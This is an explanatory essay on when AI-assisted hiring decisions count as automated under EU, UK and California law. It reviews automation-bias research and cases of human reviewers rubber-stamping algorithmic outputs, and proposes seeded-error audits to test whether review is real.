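The person's role matters here only as evidence of how small the tool's task is. Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and a tool that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them.

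The tool that produced the 42 is therefore high-risk, whatever the manager did. The European Commission gives two very similar examples. One tool scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview. The other ranks candidates for recruiters, who can override it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because its scores are "a primary input" to the decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

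Under the draft, a licence-checking tool is exempt if it reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves any problem to HR staff. If the same tool rejected unconfirmed applicants by itself, it would no longer match the draft's example, because it would be selecting candidates.

The draft also narrows the exemption for tools that check finished work. Freshfields explains that "improving" a human result differs from reviewing it, and that the tool must not be meant to produce a materially different result or to alter anyone's legal or economic position. Software whose warnings lead a manager to reverse rejections, as in the earlier example, seems to exceed this limit. Yet the examples of permitted quality assurance include flagging errors in finished work, so the boundary is unclear.

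Providers can't avoid the test by splitting up a system. If one component searches for candidates, another summarises their applications and a third ranks them, the Commission would assess them together as a single system. It takes the same approach to AI agents that work together.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas under the other laws a person's involvement can remove duties. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which few laws do. The people assigned to oversight must be able to remain aware of this bias, particularly when the system supplies information or recommendations for human decisions. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it.

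Article 14 creates a duty to make good oversight possible. It sets no limit on how often a manager may follow the tool, and a manager who understands automation bias can still succumb to it. Compliance with the article therefore doesn't prove that a person made a particular decision. Employers also can't cite compliance yet, because the EU has postponed these obligations to December 2027.

### One application, five outcomes

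The tests give the same result in the extreme cases but differ in the cases between them. The table applies the wording of each test to five things that might happen to the application that scored 42. It has two GDPR columns, one for the manager's rejection and one for the score behind it.

| What happens | GDPR: is the rejection automated? | GDPR after SCHUFA: is the score an automated decision? | UK, on the ICO's draft | California | AI Act |
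| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It ranks 870th and nobody opens it | Yes | Yes | Automated | Automated | High-risk |
| The manager rejects it unopened because it is below 50 | Yes | Yes | Automated | Automated | High-risk |
| The manager reads it and follows the score, as in nearly every case | Probably not | Probably | Unclear | Probably human | High-risk |
| The manager finds it borderline and the score tips the balance | No | Unclear | Human, if the manager understands the tool | Human, if the manager can interpret the score | High-risk |
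| The manager rejects it over the licence before seeing the score | No | No | Human | Human | High-risk |

The tests differ most on the manager in the third row. This manager has the authority to override the tool, knows how it works and reads every application, but nearly always reaches the decision the score indicates. California's conditions concern what the person knows, reviews and may do, and this manager seems to meet all of them. The SCHUFA test concerns how much the result depends on the score, however diligent the manager is. The ICO's draft combines elements of both, requiring authority and training but also "actual impact on the outcome".

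But close agreement with a tool can mean either that the manager defers to it or that the tool is good and the manager would have reached the same conclusions alone. In the second case, it seems harsh to say that a machine decided. To tell the difference, a court would need evidence of what the manager thinks without the score, and employers seldom have any.

The last row shows a drawback of the AI Act's approach. The score had nothing to do with that rejection, but the provider must still meet every requirement for a high-risk system. This is defensible because the provider has to build the tool before anyone knows which managers will rely on it. But it means that the "high-risk" label doesn't explain why this applicant was rejected.

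### Is the scope too narrow?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, thinks the UK has drawn the line between human and automated decisions in the wrong place. In its comments on the ICO's draft, EPIC (2026) fears a "massive loophole" for decisions by people who act solely on a system's conclusion. An organisation could have an employee press a button while the software makes every decision that matters.

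EPIC's reading of the draft is not quite right. The rules still apply when an employee only presses a button, because that is not meaningful involvement. EPIC's worry is more convincing as a prediction of how organisations will behave, because each deployer classifies its own process first and the applicant can't see whether anyone opened the file.

The available figures give some support to that worry. In the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO observes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that many of those systems keep some human involvement, but the label can't establish that. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's own inquiry into recruitment found many employers using the same label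 for tools that in practice decided without meaningful review. The impact assessment also reports that, of AI applications in UK finance, 55% involve automated decision-making but only 2% are fully autonomous. Most of the 55% must therefore involve some human input, so "automated" has a looser meaning there than in Article 22A.

EPIC also argues that the ICO underestimates the burden of challenging a wrong decision. People have to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food support. A job applicant may win a challenge after the employer has hired someone else. This is a good reason to care about how decisions are made in the first place, but it also applies to bad human decisions.

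There is a serious case for regulating real decision support lightly. In *What is ADM?* (2026), the ICO credits automation with faster and more consistent decisions, based on criteria that an organisation can audit. In a survey cited in the impact assessment, 34% of larger UK firms named compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. The European Commission defends its closed list of high-risk uses as a way to avoid burdening most systems unnecessarily. The right to human intervention also adds less when a competent person has already considered the case.

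A rule that imposes lighter duties when a person is really involved in a decision can also encourage that involvement. If an employer owed the same duties whether or not a manager read the applications, it would have one less reason to pay the manager to read them. But the same rule also rewards the appearance of involvement, which costs the employer much less.

How well a narrow scope works therefore depends heavily on who has to prove that a person took part. The ICO's draft advises organisations to keep a record of how the person took part. If a deployer had to produce that record before claiming the benefit of human involvement, the button-presser in EPIC's example would be of little use to it. But if the deployer only has to assert that a manager was involved, the applicant has to disprove it with evidence that only the deployer holds.

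The AI Act suggests another way to keep the scope narrow, which is to exempt tools because their tasks are minor rather than because a person is involved. This keeps interview schedulers and file indexes lightly regulated without anyone having to judge how much thought a manager gave a decision. But it works only for tools designed to have little influence. A score can decide one application and have no effect on the next, so someone still has to find out how the manager used it.

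## How often do people follow AI output that is wrong?

The rate varies with the task, the people, and the denominator the researchers use. In the experiments below, military cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in about 8% of the cases where they received one, while online workers left 69% of one type of AI error uncorrected.

Researchers focus on wrong output because it lets them distinguish people who defer to a tool from people who reach the same conclusions alone. Both make the same decision when the tool is right. But if the tool misreads a start date and gives a good applicant a low score of 42, a manager who defers to it will reject the applicant, while one who judges independently probably won't. Most experiments therefore plant errors in the AI output. Several use no AI and instead show participants suggestions that the researchers wrote and labelled as AI.

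### Commission and omission

An error of commission means acting on wrong output, as when the manager rejects our applicant because of a score of 42 based on a misread date. An error of omission means missing something because the system didn't flag it. For example, if the tool normally flags implausible dates but doesn't flag one that our applicant mistyped, a manager who would have questioned the date without the tool may accept it.

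Most experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to stage. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a rarer test of omission, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the set with AI errors. But the readers saw the same images both times, and the AI had given them no false information about any particular spot.

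The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed in 2010 that both errors come from the way people allocate attention. Someone who supervises an automated system usually has other work to do. If the system has been reliable, they shift their attention to that work and check the underlying evidence less often, or look at it without taking it in. They then accept a wrong output, or fail to look for problems when no alarm has sounded. On this account, experts are vulnerable too, and practice or instructions won't reliably prevent these errors, because shifting attention away from a reliable system is sensible most of the time.

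The eye-tracking data from the breast-screening study fit this account, since the AI changed where readers looked only when its prompts were wrong. But competition from other tasks can't be the whole explanation, because researchers have also observed automation bias in people with a single task. This suggests that the difficulty of checking an output matters in itself.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

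Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology professionals, just over half with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen, which gave 560 assessments with AI. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI was also wrong. The researchers report this as the automation bias rate and note that an earlier review found 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

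But this mistake was impossible in many of the 560 assessments, because the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The overall rate is a product of three others:

share of all decisions spoiled = (how often the AI is wrong) × (how often the person would have been right in those cases) × (how often the person then switches)

Suppose a manager assesses 100 applications and the tool is wrong about 10. Alone, the manager would have been right about 8 of those 10, but adopts the tool's answer in 4 of the 8. The manager also switches to the tool's answer 8 times when it is right. The same behaviour then produces four different rates:

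| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions that the tool spoiled, out of all decisions | 4 of 100 | 4% |
| Switches to the tool's answer that were for the worse | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Right first judgments overturned, where the tool was wrong | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Wrong outputs that became the final decision | 6 of 10 | 60% |

If the provider halves the tool's errors and the manager behaves as before, the 4% falls to 2% while the 50% stays the same. An employer can use the 4% to estimate total harm, but the 50% is more useful for assessing the manager.

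Rosbach and colleagues don't report how many of the pathologists' assessments combined a right first judgment with a wrong AI estimate, so the equivalent of the 50% can't be calculated from the published results. It could easily be several times the 7%. If the AI's estimate had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 images, and the pathologists alone had been right about 80% of the time on those images, 112 assessments would have fit that description. The 38 reversals would then be 34% of them.

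In the published figures, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches (57%) were for the worse. Yet the AI improved their estimates on average. Without time pressure, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A tool can therefore make people more accurate overall and still lead them to reverse more decisions wrongly than rightly.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later, crossing the threshold without any AI influence. No group repeated the task without AI, so the number of reversals due to this ordinary variation is unknown.

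The choice of denominator also doubles the rates in a military experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants saw an aircraft briefly, decided whether it was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Among only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

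Even these figures include people whose first answer was already wrong. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the real trials were as accurate, cadets abandoned roughly 11% of their correct first answers and the public roughly 35%.

A score of 52% is close to guessing when there are only two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. So the public's higher rate may partly reflect a weaker grasp of the task. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they can't attribute it to military training because cadets differ from the public in many other ways, fewer than half of those invited took part, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

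### How much wrong advice lowers accuracy

Another approach is to compare people's accuracy when the AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers prepared the "AI" suggestions themselves. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

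Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a larger difference by experience. Twenty radiology residents read written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, the share of cases in which early-stage residents recommended the right next step fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. For advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, the share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. Each group had only ten residents, so the evidence that wrong estimates hardly affect advanced residents is only suggestive.

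Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which exaggerates the harm of wrong advice. If the early-stage residents would have got 60% right with no AI, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only 15 percentage points. The rest of the 32-point drop is the 17 points that right advice added.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers counted the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. How many errors the workers caught depended on the type of error:

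- They caught 82% of the figures with mistyped or invented digits.
- They caught about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category.
- They caught 31% of the figures that broke the definitions in the instructions.

Deference is not a safe explanation for the remaining 69% of that last group, because people who don't understand an accounting rule will accept wrong figures and reject correct ones, with or without AI. Only 21% of workers accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules. Because every group received suggestions, the experiment can't show how many of the missed errors the AI caused.

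Hiring tools can also make errors of both types. A manager can find a misread employment date by comparing the tool's summary with the CV. The manager would need an independent idea of what the score should have been to see that a tool penalises short stays in a job too heavily.

The experiment closest to our applicant's situation is *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 University of Washington study of racially biased AI recommendations in hiring. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, which is the top of a range and not an average.

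A manager would find this sort of error especially hard to catch. If two applicants are equally good, recommending either is defensible, so a manager who checks carefully will find nothing wrong. The fault shows only across many cases, as with summaries that mention career breaks for only some applicants, so experiments that count planted errors one at a time can't detect it either.

### Would the same advice from a person do less harm?

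Automation bias is the tendency to trust machines too much. Wrong advice from a colleague can also mislead people, so only the difference between the two effects is specific to AI. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received identical wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

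Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found a difference between how teachers responded to wrong marks from an AI and from a colleague, but only for one direction of error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise marked 5 out of 10 and told them that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers received a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, then gave their own mark.

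When the mark was too harsh, teachers who believed it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark, and those who believed it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away, a difference of about 14%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, which is the basis for the researchers' headline figure of 22%. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

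The label therefore had a real but small effect compared with that of the mark itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out, and even those who thought a colleague had made the mistake corrected only about half of it on average, with the right answers listed in front of them. The AI label made teachers less willing to correct the mark when the student's work deserved an 8, and a good applicant with a 42 is in the same position as that student.

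### Ignoring AI that is right

People also reject good output. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer human judgment, whether one's own or someone else's, even when an algorithm is more accurate. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2015 in which people rejected algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even though the algorithms did better than humans overall.

In a trial of GPT-4 described by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases, half of them with access to the model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians who copied its answers would have done much better. The trial didn't establish why access helped so little. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions.

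Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in 44% of trials among cadets and 45% among the public. These figures are probably much too high. The 702 members of the public each completed five easy trials and received AI advice in about four out of nine, or roughly 1,560 trials. The researchers' total is 1,592, so it seems to include every easy trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as having rejected the AI. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

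People may also follow advice when it suits them and ignore it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this *selective adherence* and tested it in Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, published in 2023. They found no general tendency to follow an algorithm more than a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the experiment with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. If selective adherence occurs in hiring, a manager could override the tool often, and so look independent, while accepting its errors about one group of applicants.

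*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of people using AI systems. Their findings conflict on whether experts in a field show automation bias, even when the systems worked in the same way, by offering one suggestion for the person to accept or reject. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that poorly described tasks and too few tests with real users explain many of the contradictions.

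### What raises and lowers the rate

Experience at the task itself gives the most consistent protection against wrong advice. It reduced its effect among radiologists and residents, and the more experienced pathologists moved their estimates less towards the AI's. But very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience can also make people slower to accept good advice.

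Being comfortable with technology does not protect people from following wrong AI output. Among the teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who rated their own technological skills highly and had little effect on the rest, though these subgroup estimates are uncertain. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their workers a week before the task. Those with favourable views of AI missed more errors, while the sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. The keenest user of a tool may therefore be the wrong person for an employer to choose to check it.

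Time pressure made the pathologists' mistakes larger but not more common. The researchers limited them to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The pathologists abandoned 19 correct judgments in each condition after seeing wrong AI estimates, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it.

People correct AI output less often when correcting it takes more work. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. A form that asks managers to justify each override, which many employers would see as a safeguard, also gives managers a reason to accept the AI's output, because accepting it requires no explanation.

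A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, though the sum may have been too small to matter. Training has had mixed results. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model worsened the diagnostic reasoning of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unknown whether the course helped. The cadets did respond to information about how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing.

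A good track record can make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A short run of good results may not have this effect, since whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong made no difference in the annotation experiment.

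Better tools could therefore lead to fewer bad decisions overall but less protection for the people they misjudge. Suppose a tool is wrong about 10 in 100 applicants and the manager accepts 40% of its errors, which leads to 4 bad decisions per 100 applicants. A better tool is wrong about only 2 in 100, but the manager has come to trust it and accepts 80% of its errors, which leads to 1.6 bad decisions per 100. The employer is right to prefer the better tool. But if an applicant's score is wrong, the chance that the manager will catch the error has fallen from 60% to 20%.

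## How can real review be told from rubber-stamping?

A hiring manager's click to reject an application looks the same whether the manager spent ten minutes on the file or never opened it. According to the ICO's March 2026 report on its recruitment inquiry, many employers called their tools "decision support". Managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and pick the candidates for the next stage by hand. Employers considered this meaningful human involvement, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that it was not.

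Employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The problem mainly affected low-scoring candidates. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at these candidates' answers, or even their scores.

In the ICO's case study, a tool rates every candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of each candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the reds, so their rejections were solely automated decisions. The same manager, using the same tool, gave the greens a real review. An employer therefore has to ask what the manager did with each candidate, not just whether the manager is conscientious. Our applicant,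 with a score of 42, is probably a red.

The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and responses, has other material such as CVs available, and then decides on each person. That recruiter meets the legal test of meaningful involvement. Reviewing candidates this way is also much slower, which is a large part of why managers don't do it.

### Why reviewers stop reviewing

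The American health insurer Cigna has used a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) on claims for common, cheap tests and treatments. Software compares each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the procedure, and flags mismatches. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Using internal records, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds.

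Doctors spend 100 hours refusing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, they would spend 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 80 doctors working full time for two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that individual review would mean hiring many more doctors. He defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the tests, so Cigna had previously paid such claims. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

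Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", denied that its doctors refuse claims without examining them, and said PxDx exists to speed up payment. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Courthouse News reports that a federal judge let part of the case go ahead because Cigna's own rules require a doctor to evaluate the need for care. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027, so no court has yet decided what the doctors did.

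Spanish police are also short of time, with far more at stake. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a form, and a statistical system called VioGén uses the answers to assign a risk level, which determines how much protection she gets. Officers may overrule the level but accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. A commander in Seville described about 20 new cases a day, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women.

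In January 2022 an officer near Madrid answered the form's 35 questions about Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband killed her seven weeks later. Neighbours had heard her screams during the beating but told reporters that the police never interviewed them. Spending longer on the rating might not have helped the officer, because the police had not checked the facts that went into it.

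A review process can also be designed so that rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends what action a caseworker should consider next. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that these recommendations inform decisions on matters such as detention and removal. Citing documents released by the Home Office, it reports that caseworkers must justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and that they have longer to revise a rejection than an acceptance.

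The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) sets out the Home Office's defence. The Home Office says it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting IPIC's recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It says that accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger the action, because a caseworker still has to enter it in another system, and that IPIC recommends which case to work on, never whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this account, but it was ruling on a freedom of information request, so it didn't need to examine how carefully caseworkers review recommendations. Privacy International raised that question with the ICO in a formal complaint in August 2025.

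Both accounts of IPIC can be true. A caseworker may be encouraged to reject recommendations and still have to write a reason for each rejection. If each reason takes three minutes, ten rejections take half an hour. Accepting also creates work, since someone has to enter the action, but the caseworker doesn't have to justify the choice. In the experiment on greenhouse gas figures, people flagged fewer errors when flagging took extra work, so the complaint is plausible. To show that the form has this effect on caseworkers, the Home Office would have to change the form and compare acceptance rates.

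Fear of blame is harder to document. An officer who accepts a low score can point to the software if something goes wrong, but one who departs from it can defend the decision only with their own judgment. Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote a European Union report covering VioGén, told the Times reporters that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. The researcher Ujué Agudo described how people afterwards credit the system with its successes and blame its failures on humans who didn't monitor it properly.

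Following the score may not protect anyone from blame. In 2016 VioGén rated Stefany González Escarraman's risk as negligible, and a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. He killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the state for failing to assess the risk adequately. None of this proves that fear of blame influenced a particular officer or judge, and nobody seems to have measured its effect.

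In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors make it rational for employees to rely on a system. This explanation fits the cases better than laziness does, because a Cigna doctor who opened every file would have scored very badly on productivity.

### Staff who corrected a faulty tool

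Reviewers sometimes catch a tool's errors on the job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a risk score that a tool computes from government records. A technical fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, so staff saw some wrong scores. The researchers compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have produced. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

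Overriding was therefore harder than agreeing, as with IPIC, but the hotline staff still did it. They probably could because they knew things the score left out, such as what the caller had said, though the study can't establish that this was the reason. They also followed some of the wrong scores. The doctors using PxDx had nothing to compare with the software's result if they never opened a file.

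This comparison is useful well beyond child welfare. Let *f*ᵣ be the share of right outputs that a reviewer follows and *f*ᵥ the share of wrong outputs that they follow. A rubber-stamper follows every output, so both equal 1. For a perfect reviewer, *f*ᵣ is 1 and *f*ᵥ is 0. The gap between the two measures how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones. The hotline's staff followed a larger share of right outputs than wrong ones.

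### Agreement rates, time and overrides

Employers rarely know which outputs were wrong, so they tend to count what they can see. The most common measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI output. If the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, then

agreement rate = *p* × *f*ᵣ + (1 − *p*) × *f*ᵥ

With a good tool, *p* is close to 1, so the second term is close to 0. But that term contains *f*ᵥ, the quantity that distinguishes real review from rubber-stamping.

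Suppose a tool is right in 95% of cases and a perfect reviewer checks 20 of its outputs. The reviewer will agree with all 20 if the tool made no mistakes in them, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rubber-stamper will always agree with all 20. An auditor who initially thought the two were equally likely should therefore raise the probability of rubber-stamping only from 50% to about 74% after seeing 20 agreements out of 20. A perfect reviewer's chance of agreeing with every output doesn't fall below 5% until there are 59 cases, or 299 if the tool is right 99% of the time.

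Occasional disagreement with the tool doesn't prove that the review is real either. Suppose a tool is wrong about 5 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A perfect reviewer overrides those 5 and agrees with the tool 95% of the time. Someone who overrides 5 cases at random also agrees 95% of the time, but on average leaves 4.75 of the tool's errors in place and changes 4.75 correct outputs to wrong ones. That makes 9.5 wrong decisions, compared with 5 if every output had been accepted.

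The 95% acceptance rate for VioGén is therefore hard to interpret, though critics often cite it. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, treats it as one of its most concerning findings. The rate would be damning if VioGén were wrong about a third of the women, but much less so if it were wrong about one in twenty. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has seldom given academics access to the data, so outsiders can't easily find out how often VioGén is wrong.

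An acceptance rate can also hide real review. The Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the police protocol for a new version of VioGén, lets officers complete the form as many times as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version counts. An officer who doubts a "low" rating could interview a neighbour, correct an answer, get a "medium" and accept that. The statistics would count this as agreement, even though the officer changed the outcome. The protocol also lets officers raise the automatic level if they see signs of danger that the form misses, but gives them no power to lower it, so officers who think a level is too high will appear to agree with it.

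Agreement alone can't reveal reliance, so Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest also tracking whether people verify outputs, for example by opening the sources. Heavy reliance with little checking can be a warning sign even when the other figures look good. If a reviewer never opened a file, that is strong evidence that they didn't review its contents, although opening it is only weak evidence that they read it.

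Time per case is also better at ruling out real review than at confirming it. Nobody can weigh a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so that figure, if correct, rules out individual review. A long time proves little, because the manager may have opened a file and then done something else. Some cases also need little time. A reviewer can see in ten seconds that an applicant lacks a licence that the law requires.

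Averages cause further trouble. Suppose the manager in the ICO's case study has 200 candidates:

| Rating | Candidates | Time on each | Decisions against the rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 40 | 5 minutes | 25 rejected |
| Amber | 60 | 2 minutes | None possible, as amber recommends neither outcome |
| Red | 100 | 6 seconds | None |

The manager spends 330 minutes on the review, or 99 seconds per candidate, and departs from 25 of the tool's 140 clear recommendations (18%). The employer could truthfully report both figures, and they would suggest that the manager exercises independent judgment. But every override went against a candidate the tool had favoured, and the manager spent only six seconds on each of the 100 candidates rated red. An employer that wants to find rubber-stamping has to break down time and overrides by score, and look most closely at the group for which agreeing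 with the tool takes the least effort.

A quota for overrides would make the figures a worse measure of real review, since managers could meet it by overriding at random. The Home Office is right not to set targets for IPIC, whatever the merits of its form.

Bad outcomes can also be a misleading test of whether review is real. The Times examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after a VioGén assessment and found that 55 of them, or 56%, had a negligible or low score. That figure alone doesn't show that review failed, because about 83% of all active cases had scores that low, so low scores were less common among the women killed than in the caseload. The comparison is rough because the deaths span many years and the caseload is a snapshot. The ministry adds that some killings happened more than a year after the first assessment or were committed by a different partner. Even a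 careful officer would have rated some of these women as low risk, because killings are rare and hard to predict.

Hiring provides even less evidence. An employer may notice when it hires someone unsuitable, but it never finds out how the 100 candidates marked red would have done in the job, so its data won't show whether the tool was wrong about any of them.

### Seeded-error tests and reliance drills

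An employer can run a seeded-error test, placing known wrong outputs among real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports have long done something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. *Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems with Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations regularly run *reliance drills* to test whether staff can recognise mistakes in AI advice.

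For our hiring manager, a test might go like this:

1. Experienced recruiters choose 20 old applications and agree that each deserved an interview.
2. The employer changes the names and details, and gives each application a false low score with a plausible cause, such as a misread employment date.
3. It mixes them into the manager's queue over several weeks, along with old applications whose scores are right.
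4. It records which false scores the manager overrides, and takes the invented applicants out before anyone writes to them.
5. It tells the manager the results.

The false scores give an estimate of *f*ᵥ, which the agreement rate couldn't provide, and the right scores give *f*ᵣ. The employer needs both, because a manager who distrusts the tool and overrides most of its scores will catch nearly all the seeded errors while learning nothing from the applications.

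A test with 20 errors can expose a manager who catches none, but it measures other managers' catch rates poorly. If a manager catches 12 of the 20, their true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The employer would do better to pool the results of all its managers and use them to judge the workflow, since caseload and the design of the form affect everyone.

A reviewer may miss an error because they deferred to the AI system or because they don't know the rules. The greenhouse gas experiment couldn't separate these causes, but an employer can, by showing the same applications, without scores, to other managers. If these managers would interview 18 of the 20 applicants and the managers who saw the false scores would interview only 8, the scores caused the errors. If both groups would interview 8, the managers need training in how to judge an application.

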